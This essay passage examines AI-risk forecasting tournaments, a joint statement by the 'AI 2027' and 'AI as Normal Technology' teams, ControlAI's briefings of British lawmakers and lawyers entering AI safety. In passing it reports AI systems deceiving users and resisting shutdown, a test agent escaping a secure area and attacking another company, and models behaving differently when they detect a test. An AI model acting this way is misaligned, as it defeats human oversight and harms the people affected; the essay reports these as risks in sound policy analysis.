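Logic partly explains why the numbers are small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a more than 10% chance of soon putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed their present one. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if testers found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening. Most of the expected narrowing therefore comes from the case in which testers find nothing and the concerned group lowers its estimates a little.

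The forecasts were also shaky. One question asked about two events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. If these happened, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% after ten minutes' thought, but at 17% after about an hour. With only eleven people in each group, many of the questions are too close together to rank with confidence.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to working together. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would cut their own to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs at all. One of them, Gus, said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", but that it would depend on why they had changed their minds. The sceptics would respond more to superforecasters growing worried, and so would the concerned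 group, to a lesser extent.

Mutual respect was therefore scarce, particularly among the sceptics. They could state the alignment researchers' arguments and were mostly satisfied with the people making them, but gave the researchers' judgement almost no weight. This may be reasonable for a forecaster, but it would cause frequent trouble in an organisation where the sceptic manages the budget and the alignment researcher decides which system is too dangerous to release.

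Much of the disagreement was about how the world works in general. The sceptics assumed that big changes usually take a long time, distrusted arguments with many steps, and thought that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group thought that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

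The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI will surpass human thinking in most economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the median date by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. An official who shares the sceptics' view could sincerely call AI a grave danger and still see no reason to hurry.

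### Forecasts since then

These probabilities predate most of the AI systems people use today. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 tournament questions that had been settled by 2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that then happened, and experts 24.6%.

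The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures do not show whether the old gap on extinction has closed, because the question was not about extinction and the experts are a broader group than the concerned participants of 2023.

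On other questions, the two kinds of forecaster have come close to agreeing. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the two groups gave nearly identical forecasts of how much AI would change society by 2040. The superforecasters had expected less change nine months earlier, and their forecasts had since moved about twice as far as the experts' had.

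Three years of AI progress probably did more to bring about this change than any discussion, although the institute did not test the cause. The change fits what the sceptics had said in 2023, that they would be moved by real demonstrations rather than theories. However, they had also expected some impressive achievements to have little effect on their views. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk would barely have changed if it did. By 2026 mathematicians were in distress over theorems that AI had proved. The 2023 answers suggest that a sceptical forecaster could accept the same news and keep the same estimate of the risk, even though a campaigner might expect the forecaster to be as shaken as the mathematicians.

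### Two opposed teams and a list of eleven points

Institute staff designed the adversarial collaboration to find disagreements. Kapoor and colleagues, whose joint article brought together the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, set out to write down what they agreed on. Some of them had first looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future, at a two-day workshop hosted by a Georgetown University research centre in July 2025, and were surprised to find hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist from outside both teams, drafted the article from conversations with the others, who revised it until they were satisfied that it stated their views. The magazine Asterisk published it in November 2025.

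The article lists eleven points, several of which are forecasts. The most important forecast concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Both teams agreed that AI will behave like an ordinary technology before strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival in the next decade would not be ordinary at all. The Normal Technology team accepted the second point because strong AGI that soon would mean their own view was wrong.

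The rest are mostly about policy. Both teams would invest in alignment research and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep current systems from autonomously controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They would require leading developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and they would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They wanted governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also warned against a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems inside a company rapidly improve themselves.

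The teams support the same measures for different reasons, which resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to start improving itself inside the companies, possibly within a few years, so it wants outsiders to see what happens there. The Normal Technology team expects real-world obstacles to slow any such process, but it thinks that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous if it happened, and that openness is useful regardless.

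The agreed forecasts may not last as long as the agreed policies. The *AI 2027* team only barely accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and one member's median date was 2030. The article also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Judging by what mathematicians were seeing a year after publication, that was too cautious. A call for independent audits doesn't depend on either prediction.

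The list leaves out the issues the teams had already argued over. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team had attacked six of the other side's theses, including that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without solving alignment, and that society can set some dangers apart as "speculative" and give them lower priority. The joint article mentions the disagreement about control but does not settle it, and it neither ranks the dangers nor gives a shared probability of catastrophe. It also takes no position on delaying superintelligence, which the *AI 2027* team later recommended in *AI 2040*. The Normal Technology team has explained, on AI as Normal Technology, why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

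### Different estimates, the same decision

Some of the sceptical forecasters thought the disagreement about numbers should not affect policy much. One argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". Others called 1% a high risk. If officials reason this way, campaigners don't need to persuade them to raise their estimates, and time spent arguing over the numbers could go into drafting rules.

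How far this works depends on a measure's downsides. Suppose a policy removes a tenth of the existential risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect it to fall by two percentage points, and someone who puts it at 0.12% would expect a fall of about a hundredth of a point. Both could support a rule requiring companies to publish their safety tests, because it has few downsides and other benefits. A ten-year halt to AI development, which might also delay new medicines, could look essential to the first person and reckless to the second, even if they understood each other perfectly.

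The same thing would happen if the two teams of writers had to share a research budget. Both consider alignment research worthwhile, but the *AI 2027* team expects other safeguards to fail once AI becomes far more capable than people. It therefore has reason to put most of the money into alignment, while the Normal Technology team has reason to spend more on those safeguards. They didn't have to make that choice to write the article. They also risked little by taking part, as did the forecasters, whom the institute paid whether or not they agreed with each other.

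It is also unclear how much the writers' mutual understanding contributed. They had debated one another in public before the workshop, which probably made the drafting easier. But people often call for audits and whistleblower protection without having studied their opponents, and each team might have signed the same list if it had received the list separately. The conversations may mainly have revealed an agreement that already existed. That would still be useful, because a legislator who saw the teams quarrel in public could easily have thought they agreed on nothing.

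The writers planned to move on to the harder task of developing measurements that would show early on whether the world is heading for the future in *AI 2027* or the one in *AI as Normal Technology*. This requires each team to say in advance what evidence would count against its own forecast, and the other team to accept the test as fair.

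## Briefings for British parliamentarians

The campaign group ControlAI gives British lawmakers who agree to meet it a briefing of about 45 minutes. Nearly half of those who didn't already support the campaign then signed a public statement containing the word "extinction". By comparison, the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent 80 hours on the arguments about AI and finished with almost the same estimate of the risk. The two results aren't directly comparable, because signing a statement is much easier than revising a probability and most of the lawmakers knew little about AI beforehand. Still, the campaign is close to a test of the view that outsiders need only take the risk seriously, and it has run long enough to see what some of the signatories did next.

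### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. It plans to tell everyone involved in democratic decisions about the risk and ask each of them to take a public position. When it began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024, it had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, an economist by training who leads this work, describes the approach in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). ControlAI started with politicians who had shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so it began emailing lawmakers with no known interest, kept writing to those who did not answer, and asked those it met to suggest a colleague.

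The campaign cold-emails each lawmaker, then tries to get them to attend a briefing, give a signature, speak publicly about the risk, and finally act in Parliament, such as by putting a question to a minister or proposing an amendment to a bill.

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, and one in three had signed. They came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. According to a second post by García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the total had reached 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff only. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. The number of signatures then rose steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing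 their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

Most lawmakers knew AI only from occasionally using a chatbot, for instance to help with a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". The briefings therefore begin with how developers make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI system on large amounts of data and cannot easily tell why it does what it does. ControlAI's phrase for this is "grown, not built". Many lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, nobody programmed it to. García Martínez then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate their safety before the public uses them.

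Some objections had little to do with AI. One lawmaker was sure a company's board would stop a dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm. Others suspected technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. The briefers replied that scientists with no such interest had given the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

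### The word "extinction"

The campaign's statement first cites the 2023 call by Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, the campaign asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

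When ControlAI showed this text to a number of MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it. García Martínez sometimes thought they were right, but kept the word because leading experts used it. More than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026. García Martínez concluded that people should ask how many people a piece of advice comes from, and should demand much more evidence before changing a central message than before changing a detail.

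The episode counts somewhat against the view that AI safety advocates should learn from professionals, since the people who gave the bad advice worked in Parliament and knew their colleagues. They were wrong that nobody would sign, but they may have been right that the word put many people off. ControlAI did not offer any lawmakers a version without it, so nobody knows how many more would have signed a milder text.

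ControlAI is frank about the scale of the danger, but it relies on outside experts' authority to get a hearing. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and an adviser from a small non-profit lacks the standing to be believed. It works better to hand lawmakers the list of experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and let them read the names. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." The briefer can then explain why these people are worried.

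### Who signs and what they sign

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them from the UK Parliament, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the EA Forum. They report that about 48.5% of lawmakers signed after a meeting, excluding those who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting.

That percentage counts only people who agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject, not lawmakers who found the invitation absurd and deleted it. The rise from one in three to almost one in two understates the change, because the later figure covers the whole campaign. The rate for meetings after May 2025 must have been higher, perhaps 60% if all 160 or so meetings were first meetings. The increase has several possible causes, since by then the briefers had practised, were meeting people whom friends had introduced, and could show them a long list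 of colleagues who had signed.

Judging by the same figures, meetings seem to have produced at most about 80 of the 125 signatures. The rest, roughly a third, apparently came from people who signed by email or before their briefing had started, and who needed only the text and the names already on it. ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives. British subscribers had used it to send more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with only five to ten signatures.

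Signing the statement commits a lawmaker to rather little, because it neither obliges anyone to vote for a bill nor specifies what the regulation should contain. Its sentence about extinction reports what experts have said, so a lawmaker can sign while doubting that they are right. Labour had already promised binding regulation, so Labour signatories were asking their government to keep its word. Lawmakers do take some risk by putting their names beside a claim that voters may find strange, and the risk was greater for the first few.

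### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was impressive. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found, and that donating more to it would be an excellent use of money for people worried about superintelligence. They declare an obvious potential conflict of interest, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on their draft.

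| Campaign and year it began | Supporters | Time taken | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | Signed the statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 246 lawmakers | about 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| The People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | about 12 months | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a Commons motion on a climate law |
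| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a network with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | about 50 lawmakers | about 3 years | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK, 1986 | over 375 lawmakers | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge, 2025 | 1,152 local councillors | about 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
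| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind |

The last two campaigns recruited different kinds of people, so their totals are of little use for judging ControlAI. Zero Hour, a small organisation that asked lawmakers to back a specific position, is the closest match. It gained about 45 supporters a year, compared with ControlAI's 94, but it had only one or two people working on Parliament, while ControlAI had about three. The number of supporters gained per person was therefore roughly the same.

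ControlAI also looks slower if one counts only MPs, who have to face voters. About half of its 93 supporters at Westminster are MPs, so it recruited around 46 in 16 months, or 7% of the Commons. The People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year, but it had big advantages, including a sympathetic press, a poll showing 61% public support before it began, and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask gathered MPs even faster, though adding a name to a Commons motion is a small commitment.

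lgonza and the co-author give ControlAI extra credit because its subject was so new. When it began, they write, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Novelty makes a campaign harder to explain, but it can also make support cheaper. In 2024 no party had a settled position on superintelligence, and few voters would have punished an MP for opposing it.

The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum it wanted. Both campaigns achieved more than ControlAI had by May 2026, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge in the case of the referendum. lgonza and the co-author also found that ControlAI was weakest in its access to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, but only about one with ControlAI. Backbench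 MPs and peers can press a government to act, but ministers usually decide which laws Parliament has time to pass.

### What a briefer learned in Parliament

jenn had doubted that people skilled at working with institutions would ever write down what they know. García Martínez's two posts are an attempt to do that, though the second compares briefing to tennis. Reading a champion's memoir and queuing for Wimbledon had taught García Martínez a good deal about the game without improving the serve.

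Much of the advice concerns honesty. ControlAI gives every party the same message. An adviser who changes it to please one party will eventually lose the trust of them all, because the inconsistency will become obvious. Whether a politician was Conservative or Labour mattered less than García Martínez had expected. It made more difference whether they had studied computer science, worked on a problem like climate change that countries must solve together, or had a child in the technology industry. García Martínez also recommends admitting when a question is outside one's expertise and being open about how certain one is, because so many people in Parliament try to sound sure of themselves that sounding confident makes little impression.

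One lawmaker interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The lawmaker did not want to go home very aware of a problem but no better able to act on it. García Martínez has since raised possible next steps much earlier in the conversation. This is a small example of mutual respect as defined earlier, since the briefings changed because of what a politician knew about the job.

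García Martínez also learned to accept coffee from MPs. At a short meeting that was already running late, an MP offered to fetch drinks. García Martínez looked at the long queue and declined, but a colleague asked for a black americano. The colleague explained afterwards that people who cannot spare five minutes look as if they want to sell something and leave.

A friendly meeting can be misleading, though, because British politicians rarely tell visitors that it was a waste of time. García Martínez therefore looks for a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event as signs of interest. Officials in Cumbria might have avoided some mistakes if they had been similarly suspicious of the farmers' polite silence.

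The second post also recommends deciding in advance which parts of a policy are essential. García Martínez compares losing a proposal over a minor detail to losing a building permit over a windowsill. Someone who would accept either a carbon tax or emissions trading, for example, can let the legislature choose. To compromise this way on AI, an adviser has to know which safeguards the technology needs and which ones Parliament might accept.

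This is one campaigner's explanation of why the campaign succeeded. Another team might have collected as many signatures without following advice such as ordering coffee. But some of the advice comes from changes García Martínez made after something went badly, which makes it more informative than a list of virtues.

### Repeating an argument and understanding it

ControlAI wants lawmakers to be able to explain the danger in their own words. García Martínez thinks a politician who remembers only a pleasant meeting will be reluctant to speak about the danger, so the briefings supply short, memorable points. Several of these points appeared in a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

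Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the debate and thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech. Baroness Foster told the peers that developers grow AI systems rather than build them piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith repeated a remark by the head of the AI company Anthropic that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. García Martínez had recommended that remark as a talking point eight months earlier. Baroness Cass left out some of her quotations because earlier speakers had used them. Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight.

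Listeners can seldom tell from a four-minute speech whether the speaker understands a point or is repeating a good line from someone else. Peers often rely on outside groups for briefings, but several spoke from their own knowledge. Baroness Harding proposed a commission like the one that settled Britain's rules on embryo research in the 1980s. That commission limited experiments to 14 days when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies.

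A second debate three weeks later is more revealing, because Lord Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI, asked about a specific remedy, an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hardly anyone in Parallel Parliament's record of the debate dismisses the danger, but the speakers disagree about what to do. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope". Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko had discussed a moratorium with colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and expected it to be unenforceable. He backed Harding's commission instead, and asked the government to consult on regulation, including the pros and cons of compelling companies to let the institute test their models.

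Lord Markham accepted that a 10% risk was "pretty significant" but still opposed a halt. He argued that North Korea or al-Qaeda could build superintelligence in secret more easily than a nuclear weapon, and that whoever got there first would probably take everything. This is mainly an objection to a one-sided halt, and Hunt had proposed an international agreement. Markham would presumably reply that an agreement becomes one-sided if someone cheats. His argument depends on how easily a country could hide the work. In the earlier debate, Goldsmith had suggested that advanced chips and huge data centres are scarce enough to monitor. An hour with someone who knows the chip industry might change Markham's mind. Another briefing on extinction probably wouldn't, because he already takes the risk seriously.

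Supporters of ControlAI's campaign can also want quite different things. Baroness Berger, one of its most prominent allies, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a threat and investing seriously in Britain's own AI, where she feared the country was falling behind. The campaign can accommodate both aims because its statement praises specialised AI. This resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement, and it will hold only as long as "British AI" doesn't mean a British attempt to build the most powerful models.

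The lawmakers have mostly just agreed with ControlAI and given a brief, sometimes borrowed, explanation of the danger. Much of the understanding is on the part of ControlAI's advisers, who have learned how little time an MP has, what a backbencher can do, and why a polite reply means little. Lobbyists have long worked this way, and it suits a campaign that wants signatures and speeches. It works less well when lawmakers must choose between a moratorium and compulsory testing, because they have to weigh technical claims they cannot check themselves.

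### Plain warnings and softened ones

García Martínez's results bear on a dispute about how much to tell those in power about the danger. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, partly supports Alfour's complaint about policy organisations that try to seem respectable. In a 2026 apology, quoted by a commenter on jenn's post, Ball admitted that he and others in AI policy had made milder statements in public than in private.

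Ball describes a related difficulty in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he calls the Action Plan a strange "hermeneutics exercise", or exercise in interpretation. He wrote the plan for Washington as it was then, but hoped it would later have readers who took highly capable AI more seriously. A government can accept a text like this when it would reject a blunter one, but an official who doesn't know what the writer privately expects may think the mild version is the whole warning.

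Softened language can therefore mislead even when every sentence is true. If most experts moderate their language because they think their audience isn't ready, the audience hears little alarm and concludes that there is little to worry about. The audience's calm then gives each expert another reason for restraint. ControlAI hopes to break this pattern by asking for public signatures, so that a lawmaker who is privately worried can see that others are too. The faster growth after the first 40 or 50 names fits that explanation, though most campaigns recruit more easily once they look popular.

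The Australian commenter's advice to start with smaller worries came from dealing with senior officials, who have to defend a decision to ministers and carry it out. ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers and peers, who can raise a remote danger without having a policy ready. Its results show that many of them will listen to a direct warning. Neither group's response is good evidence of how the other would respond.

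ControlAI has itself been gradual in one respect. Its statement is direct about the danger but asks only for binding regulation, although the organisation wants a ban. García Martínez writes that the team focused more directly on prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue more fully. This is not dishonest, because ControlAI openly campaigns for a ban, but a lawmaker who signed in early 2025 agreed to much less than the campaign asked for 18 months later. The moderate request also helps explain why so many people signed a statement with such a blunt first sentence.

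### From signatures to a bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further than most signatories when he and a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. ControlAI, which advised on the amendment, calls these "kill switch" powers. The amendment would also require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

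According to lgonza and the co-author, this was the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. The Commons had not considered it by early May. In November, the government promised to pass the bill and announced its own amendment, on whether the new cyber rules should cover government services. The government did not mention a power to shut down AI.

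In July Sobel argued on the website PoliticsHome that the government should treat superintelligence as a national security priority. On 8 September he introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Britain and to provide for monitoring. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that it covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get around the people meant to control it. The bill would restrict steps towards such systems, create criminal offences punishable by fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban.

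Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Foster and Goldsmith, who had both spoken in January, were also in the group. The campaign had led these lawmakers to do more than sign a mild statement. But the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law, and such bills very rarely pass without government support.

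Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. If that is right, MPs did not properly debate Sobel's bill on the 13th. Lake, the Welsh MP due to lead the later debate, planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to lead international talks during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

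Sobel's record is good evidence that an outside group can work closely with a lawmaker on a demanding task. ControlAI supplied a legal text and an argument, and Sobel knew how to bring them before the house. He worked with the group repeatedly over at least six months, rather than acting independently after a short briefing. Most of the other signatories have done much less.

### What ControlAI can take credit for

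ControlAI's campaign gave Fairfax and Lord Clement-Jones material and allies, but it did not have to persuade them that AI mattered. ControlAI writes in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" the two Lords debates, and it clearly helped, since the peers who opened them thanked it. But Fairfax told the house he had first spoken about the danger in his twenties and had returned to it two years before the January debate. He framed his question around a recent warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Clement-Jones, another of ControlAI's named supporters, had co-chaired Parliament's group on AI for nine years.

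The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from another campaign, PauseAI, for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the second post, García Martínez names two further causes: fake sexual images made with AI had turned an obscure harm into a political problem, and people could see how quickly the technology was changing. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from a secure area and attacked another company. Berger could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find the story. By the end of that month, Britain had a new prime minister, and its AI minister attended cabinet.

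Ministers had reason to change their tone apart from anything ControlAI told them. According to Parallel Parliament, Berger asked the government in February 2026 when it expected superintelligence, and Lord Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. He was already citing the government's own AI Security Institute as its source of advice on serious risks.

The same institute visibly contributed to the most important statement so far, which Burnham made to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, traced his warning to conversations with the institute and the leaders of AI companies, and did not mention ControlAI. Burnham had spoken to the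 heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the statement, and had asked the institute to publish the letter it had briefed him with. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A recent cyberattack on the ministry that pays benefits, probably carried out with AI tools, made the warning more urgent.

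ControlAI may have contributed indirectly. Dozens of lawmakers had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency for an agreement on superintelligence, and he promised to put AI at the top of its agenda. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's Office by February, although that was before Burnham took over. There is no way to know whether he would have made the same speech without the campaign.

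His proposal also differs from ControlAI's. Burnham wants countries to agree that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts should check their work, and that AI should serve the public. ControlAI wants countries to ban superintelligence because it thinks nobody knows how to control it. A government could support all of Burnham's principles and still let companies continue towards superintelligence under supervision. By the end of November, ControlAI and the prime minister had both said publicly that people could lose control of AI, but they still disagreed about whether to ban the systems that might cause it.

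## Lawyers and experienced managers entering AI safety work

If Parliament ever passed a law like Sobel's, company lawyers would have to work out what it required. Knowing what the drafters were trying to prevent would help them do this, and the drafters would write a better law if they understood how companies respond to rules. Lawyers and managers who join AI safety organisations have to work even more closely with researchers, because they share half-finished plans every day. Most of these newcomers already take the danger of AI seriously, so persuading them further would do little to improve the work.

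### A weekend competition for lawyers and researchers

Katalina Hernandez is a lawyer who moved into AI safety research after working in the technology industry. She suspected that companies would examine their contracts with AI developers much more closely if their senior lawyers understood how AI models fail. In her view, most law firms check the clauses on privacy and intellectual property but don't ask whether the model's behaviour could drift and wreck the deal six months after signing.

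Hernandez organised the AI Safety Law-a-thon to bring lawyers and technical researchers together. She ran it with AI-Plans, a group that had already run technical competitions. It took place in London and online on 25 and 26 October 2025, and each team was to pair one lawyer with one researcher. More than 45 lawyers signed up within about two days. Hernandez had expected mostly students but got senior lawyers from large companies and people who advise regulators. She was still at least 40 researchers short, although researchers could attend free. AI-Plans' event page, *AI Safety Law-a-Thon*, lists 140 attendees but does not break them down by profession.

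The teams could choose from three problems. In the first, a developer trains a model, a software company builds a product on it, and a broker uses the product, which discriminates against people. The teams had to work out which of the three businesses is liable. The second concerned large AI developers' standard contracts, which push most of the liability onto customers. Teams prepared a technical risk assessment to support a customer's counterclaim.

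The third shows most clearly why a lawyer and a researcher would need each other. Suppose a company adapts a developer's model and the adapted version harms someone. The court has an expert test the original model, the harm does not reappear, and the court blames the company that adapted it. But if the original model fails in this way once in 10,000 uses, an expert who runs it 1,000 times would see no failure about 90% of the time. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A researcher would know this, but might need a lawyer to explain that a court could treat a clean test as proof. Without the researcher, the lawyer might not see what was wrong with the test.

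Before the event, a commenter with a legal background doubted that busy professionals would give up a weekend for it, and feared it would be "a nice social" that achieved nothing substantial. The turnout showed that professionals would come. It is harder to tell whether the event achieved anything substantial, because AI-Plans does not appear to have published the teams' work or the five judges' assessments of it.

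### The people who apply the law

In 2026 Hernandez argued that AI safety organisations concentrate on getting laws written and neglect the people who will carry them out. Inside a company, those people are usually in-house lawyers, compliance staff and privacy officers, who are among the least likely to have heard of AI safety. If they don't care what a rule is for, she expects them to follow its wording without achieving its purpose, at least until regulators start issuing fines.

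Her main example is the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. It was meant to solve this problem by requiring many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who must be independent and report to top management. In 2023, 25 regulators analysed more than 17,000 responses about how this was working. Hernandez reports that they found officers without enough resources, expertise or independence. Enforcement was also weak. The campaign group noyb found that regulators had not decided 85.9% of the 800 or so complaints it had filed over five years. Ireland's regulator had imposed about €4 billion in fines over six years but collected about €20 million.

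Companies are now giving much of the responsibility for AI governance to their privacy and legal teams. In a 2025 industry report that Hernandez cites, each held 22% of it, while security teams held 5%. Where privacy teams were in charge, 67% were confident about the EU's AI Act, compared with 36% where IT departments were. That confidence may only mean that privacy teams are used to regulatory paperwork.

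When Hernandez spoke about AI safety on a panel for privacy professionals, the audience was friendly but struggled to follow, she writes in *Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher shortform*. AI safety speakers at such events say that existing law does not address the worst risks. Speakers from industry say that a company can handle AI risk by identifying each use of AI and putting it in the right legal category. Some lawyers may think "AI safety" means checking ChatGPT for security holes before staff use it.

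Lawyers who become interested tend to go into research or policy. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, and applications for its research fellowship rose 9.5-fold, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Hernandez wants more training for lawyers who will stay in ordinary companies. She and the training organisation ML4Good launched a European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, which teaches AI safety through concepts practising lawyers already use. Her employer, the AI testing company EquiStamp, backed this work, so she has some professional interest in the argument.

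A privacy specialist objected that data protection officers were never gatekeepers, because a company can ignore them when they say a plan is terrible. The specialist had met the team at Meta and found them smart, engaging and without meaningful power. Hernandez agreed that this is how it works in practice. If so, the GDPR supports her conclusion less well than she suggests, because its troubles came at least as much from officers without authority and regulators who didn't act as from ignorance. A privacy officer who understood AI safety might recognise a dangerous product sooner and still be unable to stop its release.

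Another commenter thought Hernandez was training the wrong lawyers. If very powerful AI arrives soon, only the rules inside a few leading companies may matter, and those companies employ few of the people she wants to reach. The commenter also thought that experienced professionals often try to apply their usual methods directly to AI safety, while the field needs skilled people who adopt a "beginner's mind" and rethink from scratch how to use their skills. The commenter cited the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that many people who rushed into AI safety before getting their bearings may have done more harm than good.

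Hernandez had earlier told a story about law school that suggests the opposite. Many of her classmates were paralegals and clerks who had worked on cases for years. When they answered from experience, the teacher would say they were wrong, even if they had handled such a case the day before. Eventually the teacher would explain that the exam required a different answer. A lawyer who has to start again in AI safety might learn the field's accepted answers and stop mentioning what happens in real companies.

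How much a lawyer needs to rethink probably depends on the job. A lawyer who applies the AI Act at a bank can learn a good deal about how models fail without giving up a bank lawyer's methods. A lawyer who decides what an AI safety organisation should campaign for is more likely to need a beginner's mind, because they formed their habits on problems where a court or regulator could correct a mistake afterwards.

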